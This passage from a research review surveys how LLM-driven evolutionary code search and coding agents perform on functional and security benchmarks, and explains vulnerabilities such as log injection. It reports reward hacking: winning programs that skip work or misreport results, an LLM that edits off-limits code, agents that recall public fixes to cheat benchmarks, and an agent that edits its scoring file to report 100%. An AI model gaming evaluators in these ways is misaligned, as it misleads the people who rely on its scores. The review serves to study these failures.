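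The typical run fully repaired the program, passing all the held-out tests, in only three of the 44 combinations. In several others, the search got close without producing a sound program. On a problem about splitting a list in two, for example, the pass rate of ChatGPT's code rose from 92% to 99%. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 61% chance of passing the 50 random tests used in each generation. The search drew a new 50 each time from a pool of 1,000, which made it harder for a flawed program to survive by luck.

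Evolution worked best when the LLM's first attempt had roughly the right structure. On a shopping-list problem, the pass rate stayed at zero after evolution for all four models. Pinna and colleagues give results only for the held-out tests, so their study does not show how much the programs overfitted. Their system also had fewer opportunities for exploits than one in which an LLM writes the changes, because it could combine only a limited set of Python constructs and left the imports and helper functions unchanged.

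### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The studies count different things, which can change the reported rate even for the same system, LLM and task. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of candidate programs. But without review, an exploit had the highest score in at least one of the two runs in each condition, so exploits made up at least half of the winners. The share of winners matters more to a user who deploys only the winner, while someone deciding how many programs to review needs the share of candidates.

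These studies also define failure differently, so a program could pass one study's check and fail another's. Oved and colleagues looked for winning programs that skipped work or misreported results, Pelleriti and colleagues counted any loss on private tests, and Peng and colleagues looked for access to hidden information.

Any average rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding more tasks like the Heilbronn problem to Oved and colleagues' study would lower the overall rate without making PRISM's evaluator any safer. The way the LLM edits code may also matter. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a guide to using these systems in computer systems research, warns that exploits are more likely when an LLM rewrites a whole file than when it makes small edits.

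The harness can also contribute to an exploit. In Poudel and colleagues' long run, the LLM edited code that was off limits, but OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention the markers around the editable parts.

Some samples are also very small. Two of Poudel and colleagues' first four runs ended with an exploit, so the 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is 7% to 93%. The table includes only audited searches.

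| Study and task | What the evaluator checked | What the study counted | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues: circle packing, larger model | Score, followed by an LLM review | Programs flagged as exploits | 7.8% and 16.6% | Unconfirmed flags, two runs per condition |
| Ishibashi and colleagues: circle packing, smaller model | Same | Same | 0 of about 376 | The model reviewed its own programs |
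| Oved and colleagues: transaction scheduling | Order of the transactions, but not their number | Winners that left out transactions | 3 of 120 | Few cases |
| Oved and colleagues: Cloudcast | Cost, using prices from the program's own output | Winners that sent no data; winners with false prices | 2 of 113; 2 of 113 | Seven winners could not run again |
| Oved and colleagues: PRISM | Performance, before a filter on answered requests | Winners that answered too few requests | 22 of 120 | The filter kept these out of the final results |
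| Oved and colleagues: circle packing and Heilbronn | The answer itself | Winners with invalid answers | 0 of 120 for each | Two mathematical tasks |
| Poudel and colleagues: cache policies | Accuracy, but not cache size | Winners that kept the whole cache | 2 of 4 | Very small sample |
| Pelleriti and colleagues: programming contests | Public test cases | Winners that did worse on private cases | 9 of 30 | Six of the losses were under 70 points |
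| Peng and colleagues: bin packing and job scheduling | Hidden test cases, without a sandbox | Runs that obtained hidden data | 0 of 90 | Only cheap models |
| Pinna and colleagues: repair of LLM-written code | Random samples of 50 tests | Problem and model pairs fully repaired in a typical run | 3 of 44 | Measures success, not exploits or overfitting |

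## Why working code can be insecure, and how often it is

The audits in that table checked for skipped work, wrong answers and leaked data, but none checked whether someone could attack the winning program. Functional tests seldom reveal such vulnerabilities because they use inputs the user expects, while an attacker looks for one nobody expected.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, give the example of a program that imports documents from compressed archives. An archive stores a name for each file, and a careless importer writes each file under whatever name it finds. This works for every ordinary archive, but an attacker can build one with a file called "../../settings", where each ".." means "go up one folder", and the importer will write outside its intended folder. Practically no honest user's archive contains such a name, so the error rate e on ordinary inputs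 is close to zero and thousands of realistic tests would pass, even though the program fails every time on the attacker's archive.

Security requirements are also harder to turn into tests, because they usually prohibit something whatever the input, and a finite set of tests can try only some of the ways it might happen. Functional requirements usually specify a result that the program must produce, so a test can check for that result.

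### One task and two programs

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) built CWEval, a benchmark that checks whether the same program both works and is secure. It has 119 short tasks in five programming languages and covers 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that can make software vulnerable. The task descriptions specify what the program should do without mentioning security. Each task has a functional oracle, a security oracle and at least two reference programs, one that passes only the functional oracle and one that passes both.

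One of the weaknesses is log injection. The program receives a message from outside and has to write it to a log, with the time in front. A simplified version of the insecure program looks like this:

```
def write_log(log, time, msg):
    log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

If the message "backup finished" arrives at 09:15, the program adds the line "[09:15] Received: backup finished", which is correct. But an attacker can send a message that contains a line break, with text after the break that imitates a log entry. The log then contains two lines:

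```
[09:15] Received: hello
[09:16] Received: admin logged out
```

The second line looks like any other entry, although no such message arrived. Someone who later uses the log to investigate a break-in could be misled. The secure program needs one more step, which replaces line breaks with spaces:

```
def write_log(log, time, msg):
    msg = msg.replace("\r", " ").replace("\n", " ")
    log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {msg}\n")
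```

A security oracle for this task can send a message with a line break and check that the log has grown by exactly one line. The first program fails this check and the second passes. Both programs always write the same output for single-line messages, so functional tests that use only those messages cannot distinguish them.

The pair of reference programs also checks the benchmark itself. The insecure program shows that the flaw is real and that the functional tests miss it. Because the secure program avoids the flaw and still does its job, a model's failure cannot be due to the task being impossible.

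CWEval's security oracles also check more than a program's output. They set a time limit to catch inputs that make a program run almost forever, test whether an attack has altered stored data, and run C programs with a tool that reports any memory access outside the permitted range.

### Static analysis, executed attacks and manual review

Many earlier benchmarks relied on static analysis, in which a tool searches code, without running it, for patterns that its rules associate with weaknesses. This is fast and needs no test inputs, but it misses insecure code that matches none of the tool's rules.

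CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, has a rule to flag Python code that checks a web address by looking for a trusted name inside it with certain operations, such as "in" and "startswith". Such a check is unsafe because an attacker can control an address like "example.com.attacker.net", which contains "example.com". Peng, Cui and colleagues wrote two insecure programs that differed slightly from the expected pattern, and CodeQL reported neither. It also flagged a secure program as vulnerable.

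A static analyser can miss a very large number of weaknesses that a human reader finds. SecurityEval, a 2022 benchmark, tested programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, recount that the static analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of these programs, while SecurityEval's developers found it in 73.84% by reading the code. Even if CodeQL raised no false alarms, about 68% of the programs it passed had the weakness. Copilot has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models write insecure code.

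The detector in another benchmark, CyberSecEval, did better, finding 79% of the weaknesses that people had labelled. But it works less well on incomplete code. When Peng, Cui and colleagues reran it on 1,916 samples from the benchmark that were supposed to be vulnerable, it flagged only 562.

A second method is to run the program and attack it. A successful attack shows that the vulnerability is real, however unusual the code looks. A program that withstands one attack may still be open to others. Someone also has to write the attacks for every task, which takes far more work than running an analyser.

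A test can also appear to run an attack without doing so. Wu, Ge and colleagues took many of their tasks from an existing collection of reproducible vulnerabilities, where they found that many of the tests checked the program's text instead of its behaviour. Some programs could pass just by including the right comment. Five security experts, helped by an LLM agent, rewrote the tests. The researchers then pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which have no effect when it runs, and kept a task only if the program still failed its security tests.

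Manual review can find flaws that no rule or prepared attack covers, including those that depend on the application's purpose. But it is slow, and *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) cites research in which its effectiveness varied widely.

### Why security needs a functional test beside it

A logging function that writes nothing cannot write a forged entry, so an evaluator that ran only attacks like the one above could give full marks to an empty program. To rule this out, the security test can also check that the program did its normal work. Wu, Ge and colleagues kept a task only if the project failed both the functional and the security tests without the requested code.

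Testing ability and security on separate sets of tasks can be similarly misleading. SafeCoder trains a model further on examples of secure code. When its developers tested a small model, CodeLlama-7B, with separate tasks for each property, the training seemed to make its code much more secure without reducing its ability. Peng, Cui and colleagues then tested both properties on the same tasks, using CWEval, and found that the functional pass rate had fallen from 30.8% to 15.4% and the secure pass rate from 13.8% to 7.4%.

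Among the programs that worked, the share that were secure had barely changed, from 45% to 48%. Peng, Cui and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code. General programming tasks seldom require such code, so testing on them would not reveal the loss.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) audited SafeCoder and two other methods. Of the programs that counted as secure, between 37% and 60% did not work. They also report that static analysers overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21. Their strict standard may account for part of that factor. A program counted as secure and working only if two static analysers, an LLM judge and a set of executable tests all approved it, so a single false alarm was enough to fail a sound program.

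### How often working programs fail the security tests

The studies below measured correctness and security on the same programs. An LLM wrote each program in a single attempt, or a coding agent worked on it and submitted one answer. No evolutionary search selected these programs, so the results describe code that an LLM might contribute to a search. The programs a search selects could be better or worse.

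On CWEval, GPT-4o had a functional pass rate of 80.8% and a secure pass rate of 50.2%, so 38% of its working programs failed the security tests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Llama 3.1 model, that share was between 40% and 48%. All four models date from 2024.

In each of the 392 tasks in BaxBench (Vero et al., 2025), a model must write the complete server side of an application. The tasks cover six languages, and security experts wrote attacks to test the resulting code. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, these attacks succeed against around half of the applications that pass the functional tests.

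Other benchmarks start from vulnerabilities in real projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from feature requests that had once led human programmers to write vulnerable code. (*Vibe coding* means telling an agent what the software should do and leaving the rest to it.) The agent receives the project and the request, and its answer has to pass both functional and security tests. In the first version of the benchmark (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent produced a working answer for 61% of 200 tasks and a secure one for only 10.5%. In the current version, which has 186 tasks, the same agent's secure pass rate is 11.8%, and 79.3% of its working answers are insecure.

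Chen and colleagues presented SecureVibeBench in July 2026. Its 105 C and C++ tasks are based on vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs open-source programs on large numbers of generated inputs to find faults. NameOcean's *The Reality Check Week* reports that the best of five agents gave a correct and secure answer in 23.8% of cases. The other 76.2% include answers that did not work, so this figure alone does not give the share of working programs that were insecure.

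In October 2026, Wu, Ge and colleagues ran the widest of these tests, giving six leading models 450 tasks based on 150 vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files and rebuilding a large part of the project. Functional pass rates ranged from 73.6% to 91.3%, and secure pass rates from 16.4% to 25.1%. The strongest model on the combined measure, Claude Fable 5, passed all three tasks for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. Larger tasks lowered the functional pass rate but not the security results, and agents that worked for more turns did not write more secure code.

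Agents did worst on weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, such as which users may see which records. An experienced programmer might ask about the policy before writing any code, but the agents in the study could not, because the researchers had switched off the interactive tools.

### The July 2026 test of four models

In July 2026, The Weather Report, a research organization, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It re-ran 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws in software, initiated and funded the study, but The Weather Report kept control of the design, analysis and conclusions.

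The models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* reports that 24% to 36% "of that code" was secure, while *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the same figures as the share of all answers that were both working and secure. On Checkmarx's wording, that share would be between about 20% and 34%. On either reading, more than half of the working programs had the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

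CyberSecEval tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, which allowed a comparison over time. According to Lagonsin, the earlier generation solved 44% to 61% of tasks correctly, so functional performance had improved much faster than security. In one of the two tests, the model that wrote the most correct code also wrote the least secure code.

The study also tried to improve the results:

| Change | Result |
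|---|---|
| Telling the model to follow good security practice | 1 to 8 percentage points better on the SusVibes tasks |
| Asking the model to reason harder | No gain in security, and half as many working answers |
| Listing possible attacks before writing the code | 43–49% of answers working and secure |
| The same list, plus a security review afterwards | 47–56% of answers working and secure |

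The last two changes made the work four to five times as expensive, and about half the answers were still insecure or did not work. In several cases the model's plan included the right defence but its code did not. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate comparison of models and agents. Models that understood secure-coding principles better wrote more secure code, but they often failed to apply principles they recognized.

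A model that can name a defence when asked may still be useful as a reviewer, and the gain from the added review is consistent with this. The improvement cannot all come from new knowledge, because the model already knew about the defence.

The table below compares the studies by the share of working programs that failed the security tests. This share matters most to someone who accepts any program that passes functional tests.

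| Benchmark | What the model writes | Models | Working programs that failed on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | One function | Four large models from 2024 | 38–48% |
| BaxBench | The server side of an application | Several models | About half |
| SusVibes, first version | A feature in an existing project | Claude 4 Sonnet | 83% |
| SusVibes and CyberSecEval, July 2026 | Features and short pieces of code | Four models from 2026 | 57–76% |
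| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Functions, files or large parts of a project | Six models from 2026 | 66–82% |

The last two ranges are outer limits, calculated from the lowest and highest pass rates. Although the newest models are at the bottom, the table doesn't show that code has become less secure, because the tasks changed along with the models and only repeated tests on the same tasks can show a trend.

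### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Santos de Moura and colleagues ran such a test in autumn 2026. They compared 32 models from seven companies on CWEval, taking three successive versions of each company's main model and, where one existed, a smaller, cheaper version. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks, 380,800 in total.

Every company's newest main model had a higher secure pass rate than its first. The gap between the functional and secure pass rates also narrowed significantly for all seven companies, either for single attempts or for the best of 50, but none closed it. For single attempts, the newest models' gaps ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap had been about 30 points with GPT-4o. Most of the improvement came with GPT-5, and the next version did not narrow the gap further.

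The gap between functional and secure pass rates can be a misleading measure, as the results for Google's models show. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the functional pass rate rose from 69% to 94% and the secure pass rate from 38% to about 66%, so the gap barely moved, from 31 points to 28. But the share of working programs that were insecure fell from 45% to about 30%. A user who accepts only working programs would therefore be noticeably safer with the newer model.

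An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues concluded that models were getting "smarter, but not safer". It found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only family it tested with downloadable weights. Santos de Moura and colleagues included five such families and all of them improved, so the lack of progress was probably specific to Llama.

Progress was uneven across types of weakness. Log injection remained near the maximum failure rate in every model family, although the fix takes one line. A closely related flaw, in which line breaks let an attacker add headers to a web server's response, was almost as persistent. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs, but OpenAI's next model lost part of that gain.

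In one task, newer models did worse because they wrote more general code. The program receives a text and a pattern to search for. Earlier models wrote a plain text search, while the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation that can describe many possible texts. Some regular expressions take a very long time to check. The pattern "(a+)+$" matches a run of a's at the end of a text. On thirty a's followed by a b, a typical matcher may try more than 500 million ways of dividing the a's into groups before reporting no match. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can keep the server busy with a single short request. The code would still pass a functional test with ordinary patterns, and might score higher for its flexibility.

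The programming language also made a large difference. When programs had to check the signature on a token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library won't read a token unless the programmer specifies which algorithm to accept, so the models almost always did. A safer library can therefore remove a flaw even if the model doesn't improve.

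Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a long-running test with more pessimistic results. Veracode, which also sells security tools, has models complete functions and scans the results with its own static analyser. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) reports that the average security pass rate in the summer 2026 round was 56% and had barely changed throughout the series, although GPT-5.5 reached 68%. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that Claude and GPT-6 models led the ranking by late October.

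Veracode's choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. It tests four weaknesses, including log injection, with equal numbers of tasks, so a model that always fails on log injection cannot score above 75%. CWEval covers 31 weaknesses, so progress on weaknesses other than log injection has more effect on its average. But CWEval's tasks were public before most of the 32 models existed, and some models may have seen them in training, which would exaggerate the improvement.

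Giving a model more attempts also appears to narrow the gap. For GPT-4o, the chance of getting at least one working and secure program rises from 50% with one attempt to 71% with 50 attempts. But the user still has to find that program, and cannot do so with functional tests alone because insecure programs can pass them too.

### What makes the figures higher or lower

All these benchmarks use tasks in which a security mistake is possible, and several use tasks in which someone has already made one. Wu, Ge and colleagues also preferred vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many lines and files. Much ordinary code never handles passwords or untrusted input, so the share of all LLM-written programs with a serious vulnerability is probably lower than these results suggest.

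Older studies of Copilot also found insecure code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues found about 40% of 1,689 programs vulnerable when the tasks targeted dangerous weaknesses. Fu and colleagues examined Copilot's code in public projects and found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python samples and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. The choice of tasks may explain only part of the difference, because the two studies used different methods and programmers may have corrected some of the public code before publishing it.

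Each task's security tests also focus on one known weakness. A program that avoids that weakness counts as secure even if it has another, so the secure pass rate overestimates how many programs are sound.

Most of the benchmarks leave security out of the prompt, as many users do. Peng, Cui and colleagues tried adding a sentence that asked for secure code without vulnerabilities. The secure pass rate rose by about four percentage points for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku and by one for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It fell by almost three for Llama 3.1 70B, whose functional pass rate dropped by six. These results and the small gains in the July 2026 test suggest that leaving security out of the prompt explains only a little of the gap. Naming the specific risk in the prompt might help more.

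Other details of the prompt can steer a model towards a flaw. For a CWEval task about reading YAML, a common format for settings files, the Python prompt imports an unsafe loader that an attacker can use to run their own code. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they used that loader. None of the JavaScript programs were, because the JavaScript loader is safe by default. The 80% fairly measures what happens when a project already contains an unsafe tool, but it would probably be lower with a different import line.

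Benchmark scores can also overstate how well agents write secure code. The fixes for many real vulnerabilities are public, so a model may reproduce one from memory without recognizing the danger. In an audit of agents' runs on SusVibes, the security company Endor Labs confirmed this kind of recall more often than any other form of cheating (*recall not reasoning how ai coding agents cheat security benchmarks*). In other runs, the agent's workspace contained leftover information about the solution. Agents could therefore perform worse on unfamiliar software than on the benchmark.

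Few of these studies compare LLMs with human programmers. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that security benchmarks typically analyse generated code without comparing it to matching human-written code, so a secure pass rate of 25% does not by itself mean that an LLM writes less secure code than a person. Studies that do make the comparison disagree. Egli and Balebako describe one experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and another in which novices with an assistant wrote code that worked slightly better and was no less secure. In a third study, a single programmer wrote all the human code.

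Comparing models with human programmers on SusVibes is unfair to the programmers, because the benchmark includes only features that they originally wrote with vulnerabilities. Their secure pass rate on these tasks is therefore zero, against 11.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

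## What happens to security when code is optimized by search

The security benchmarks test code that an LLM or agent submits once. An evolutionary search rewrites code many times, and if the evaluator tests only function, a rewrite can remove a security check without lowering the score. The two logging functions from the previous section, for example, get the same results on ordinary functional tests. The secure version also replaces line breaks, which makes it slightly slower and longer. A search that rewards speed would tend to select the insecure version, as would FunSearch, which favors shorter programs.

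A check can also disappear by accident. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping it, and no later rewrite restores it, the check has about a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites.

### Repeated revision without selection

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o repeatedly revise code that started out secure. They chose ten samples in C and Java, covering tasks such as password storage and database queries, and first checked them for vulnerabilities. For each sample they ran four series of ten revisions, with prompts that asked for efficiency, new features, security or simply better code. Each revision started from the previous one, and they used neither human review nor a score to reject any. They examined all 400 programs with static analysers and by hand.

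The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first revisions, 4.7 in revisions three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. The type of request made a large difference:

| What the prompts asked for | Distinct vulnerabilities | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Efficiency | 124 | 37 |
| Better code, with no details | 67 | 14 |
| Security | 38 | 7 |

Efficiency prompts, which most resemble a search for faster code, produced the most critical vulnerabilities. In one series, the first revision removed the bounds checks from a memory function to make it faster. By the tenth revision, the function had complex pointer arithmetic that could write outside its allotted memory. When the prompts asked for security, only 27% of revisions made the code more secure on balance, and GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions.

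The abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five revisions, but the paper does not give the underlying counts. The increase cannot be relative to the original samples, because they had no known vulnerabilities. The study also covers only ten samples and one model from 2024.

An evolutionary search would discard revisions that broke the code or scored badly, but a version without bounds checks could pass every functional test and be selected for its speed.

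In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise code ten times in each of 96 series, and 43.7% of the series ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. When the researchers explicitly asked the model for stronger security, the rate was still 28.6%. They then added a static analyser that rejected any revision in which it detected new vulnerabilities. This raised from 12.5% to 20.8% the share of series in which a defence disappeared or became weaker without triggering the analyser.

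Static analysers look for dangerous patterns, so they may not notice when a function stops validating its input. This explains why the analyser missed these losses, but not why they became more common. One possibility is that by rejecting revisions with flaws it could detect, the analyser left more room for revisions with flaws it couldn't. An evolutionary search that uses only a static analyser to check security could have the same problem on a larger scale.

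Chen and colleagues listed the code's existing defences and rejected any revision that removed one. Together with functional tests, static analysis and a limit on the size of each change, this reduced hidden losses to 2.1%.

Security feedback can improve code overall while some protections still disappear. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied LLMs that repaired cloud configuration files using a security scanner's findings. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73% to about 83% over as many as five repairs, although the later averages cover fewer files. Yet in 13.8% of 5,968 series of repairs, at least one check went from passing to failing.

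Many of these failures are ambiguous. If a file defines two storage areas and only one loses its encryption, the same check both passes and fails. Counting only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere lowers the rate to 3.3%, but misses real losses that affect only part of a file. Agyekum and Santos also point out that earlier studies reported the best result so far, which can never fall, so it hides these losses. Charts of an evolutionary search's best score have the same limitation.

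### Functional tests as feedback

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, tested whether LLMs write secure network software when they get functional tests to work with. Fifteen models used the same coding agent to write Python programs for four network protocols. Each model made three attempts per protocol at each of these levels:

| Level | What the agent received |
|---|---|
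| D0 | A functional specification, one attempt and no way to run code |
| D1 | The same specification, five to eight functional tests and up to three rounds of repair |
| D2 | Everything in D1, plus a security specification |

None of the functional tests included an attack. The researchers ran their attacks only on the finished programs.

One task was to write a program that forwards web requests to a server. In a typical attack, the attacker sends a request that specifies its length in two conflicting ways. The program and the server then process the request as ending at different points, which lets the attacker hide a second request inside the first. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's programs succeeded 25% of the time at D0, 42% at D1 and 25% at D2. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent introduced a new weakness when it repaired its code to pass the tests.

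The numbers are too small to support this. Four attacks on three programs make 12 runs per level, so the successes were three, five and three. All of the D1 programs also passed the first time the researchers' system ran the tests, so it never sent a failure back for repair. The agent may have made repairs earlier, while running the tests itself, but that is a guess. The median model's programs resisted every web attack at all three levels.

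Kimi-2.6 produced a more striking case on a task to reassemble messages from fragments, where attackers could corrupt the result by sending overlapping fragments. At D0, attacks succeeded no more than 9% of the time against any model's programs. At D1, Kimi-2.6's three programs passed all their functional tests, but 22 of 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, even though the notes supplied with the task listed this check as a requirement. At D2, two of 27 attacks succeeded.

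Functional tests usually do less harm than this. For the median model, the attack success rate on the reassembly task was 2% at D0 and 0% at D1. But Kimi-2.6's results show that a program can pass every functional test and still be vulnerable to almost every attack.

The security specification had a gap too. It omitted a standard defence for programs that look up internet addresses, which is to randomize which letters are capitalized in each query and reject any reply that does not copy them exactly. When asked which checks such a program needs, 13 of 14 models named this one, but none of their 42 D2 programs included it. Li and colleagues then added one paragraph requiring it, and the success rate of the corresponding attack fell from 100% to 34%. The success rate of an attack on a different check stayed at 24%.

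Writing down a security requirement can make new programs much safer, but an evolutionary search may still drop the security check unless the evaluator tests for it.

### Selecting for function and security together

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) made security part of the search. Their system evolves the agent harness that Gemini 3.6 Flash uses to write code, so the study is only indirect evidence about systems such as AlphaEvolve, which evolve the program itself.

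Most of the experiments use SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The finished code must pass functional tests and withstand a known exploit that the agent cannot see. Ninety of its tasks were divided into three equal groups. The search used one group to improve and select harnesses. The other two were held out, one with the same kinds of crash as the search tasks and the other with kinds the search had never encountered. Another 84 tasks, from the web application benchmark BaxBench, were divided the same way.

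The search has two objectives, the share of tasks on which the code works, F, and the share on which it blocks the exploit, S. The secure pass rate, J, counts only tasks on which the same code does both. It must lie within these limits:

max(0, F + S − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(F, S).

If F and S are both 70%, for example, J can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how much the successes overlap. The overlap matters because broken code may also block an exploit. When the researchers evolved a harness for security alone, S rose from 56.7% to 66.7% on the search tasks, but J stayed at 46.7%.

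The simplest way to combine the two objectives is a weighted sum,

αF + (1 − α)S,

where α is the weight on function. With equal weights, a harness can make up for a ten-point loss in security with a ten-point gain in function.

Harmony Harness uses the weighted Tchebycheff rule, which looks at how far a harness falls short of the best value seen so far for each objective. If these best values are F* and S*, the search tries to minimize

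max(λ_F (F* − F), λ_S (S* − S)),

where the weights λ_F and λ_S add up to one. Only the larger weighted shortfall counts, so further gains on the stronger objective cannot make up for it.

Suppose a search has found three harnesses:

| Harness | Function | Security | Weighted sum, equal weights (higher is better) | Tchebycheff value, equal weights (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
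| B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 11 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 70 | 20 |

The best value seen for each objective is 90. Harness B falls 22 points short on both, and half of 22 is 11. A and C each fall 40 points short on one objective, which gives 20. The Tchebycheff rule therefore selects B. No weighted sum would select B, because B always scores 68 and either A or C always scores at least 70.

If function has a weight of 0.8 and security 0.2, the Tchebycheff values are 8 for A, 17.6 for B and 32 for C, so A wins. Harmony Harness uses several sets of weights at once and keeps the best harness for each, so A, B and C can all survive as parents. A new harness can replace at most two stored ones, and only where it does better under their weights. At the end, the system picks the harness whose lower score on the two objectives is highest on the search tasks, which in this example is B.

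In the experiments, function and security conflicted less than in this example. In one run with the Tchebycheff rule but without the system's other main components, a single harness from the final generation was best on both objectives. The rule's ability to find compromises such as B may therefore have mattered little.

Yu and colleagues also compared ways of combining the objectives, keeping the rest of the system the same. The Tchebycheff rule reached a secure pass rate of 76.7% on the search tasks, compared with 70.0% for a weighted sum, a difference of two tasks out of 30. The difference was larger for security alone (93.3% against 73.3%). Treating security as a minimum requirement gave a secure pass rate of 60.0%, because this rule did not reward security beyond the minimum. Evolving one harness for function and another for security, then combining them, gave 53.3%.

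Without the other components, the Tchebycheff selection rule reached only 63.3%. One of these components separates general improvements from those that suit a single benchmark, and another plans a different sequence of steps for each task. The researchers therefore attribute their results to the whole system, not to the rule alone.

### How much security carried over to unfamiliar tasks

The researchers compared Harmony Harness with two earlier systems, giving each the same starting harness. Meta-Harness summarizes an agent's failures and rewrites its whole harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves a coding agent by letting it modify its own code. In this comparison, its reward combined function and security. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to S, the share of exploits blocked. The unfamiliar tasks are the held-out group with new kinds of crash.

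| Method | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, unfamiliar tasks | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, function only | +3.3 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | +3.3 | +17.9 | +3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both | +16.6 | +3.3 | +14.3 | +3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, single reward | +20.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +10.7 |

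One task out of 30 is 3.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. On SecRepoBench, function-only evolution blocked one more exploit on the search tasks and one fewer on the unfamiliar tasks. On BaxBench, it gained one and lost two. These results give no sign that optimizing for function improves security, but the differences are too small to show that it harms security.

Yu and colleagues describe each rate as an average of three runs, but every SecRepoBench rate in this comparison equals a whole number of tasks out of 30. That would be unlikely if the three runs had often differed, so it is safest to treat the results as counts from 30 tasks, not 90.

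The Darwin Gödel Machine's result is harder to attribute to chance. The system raised the number of blocked exploits from 17 to 23 on the search tasks, but the number stayed at 14 on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash and at 20 on held-out tasks with familiar kinds. The unfamiliar kinds of crash therefore cannot be the only reason the improvement disappeared.

The evolved agents' assumptions suggest another reason. One agent assumed that in every task the program read outside its permitted memory while decoding text. Another worked through a list of fixes, all for programs that write outside their permitted memory. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks for the agents to be selected, but were of little use elsewhere. The agents had overfit to the search tasks even though the reward included security.

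Harmony Harness raised blocked exploits from 17 to 28 on the search tasks and from 14 to 20 on the unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar tasks, the number it passed securely rose from 11 to 20, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's fell to 10. Nearly half of the gain in blocked exploits did not carry over to the unfamiliar tasks, and six more blocked exploits is a small improvement. But BaxBench also showed a gain, with three more exploits blocked on unfamiliar tasks.

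The improvements also carried over between benchmarks. A harness evolved on BaxBench raised the secure pass rate on the SecRepoBench search tasks from 46.7% to 70.0%. Those tasks were not used to evolve it, so memorized details about them cannot explain the gain. Meta-Harness's rate fell to 36.7% in the same test.

### A perfect score for insecure code

One variant of the system scored 100% for both function and security on the 30 search tasks. But when Yu and colleagues inspected the code its harness wrote, they found it was not secure.

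The variant differed from the researchers' usual method in two ways. The LLM that improved the harness could read the evaluator's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that did not lower the functional pass rate. The researchers do not explain exactly how the insecure code passed. It may have blocked the particular exploit in each task without fixing the underlying vulnerability. For example, an archive importer could reject the name "../../settings" but still accept "../../passwords".

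The harness did not get its score by tampering with the evaluator. Each evaluation ran in an isolated container without network access, and the system restored the scoring files after every round of edits. In a separate test without these protections, the agent edited the scoring file and the run reported 100% on every measure. Isolation can prevent that exploit, but search can still produce a harness optimized to pass a weak test.

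Yu and colleagues conclude that the mistake was accepting harnesses based on scores from the same tasks that the search was optimizing. They say that any acceptance rule, including theirs, must be checked on held-out security tasks. Harmony Harness also selects harnesses only by their results on the search tasks, so the researchers base their argument on the held-out results rather than the 93.3% security score from the search.

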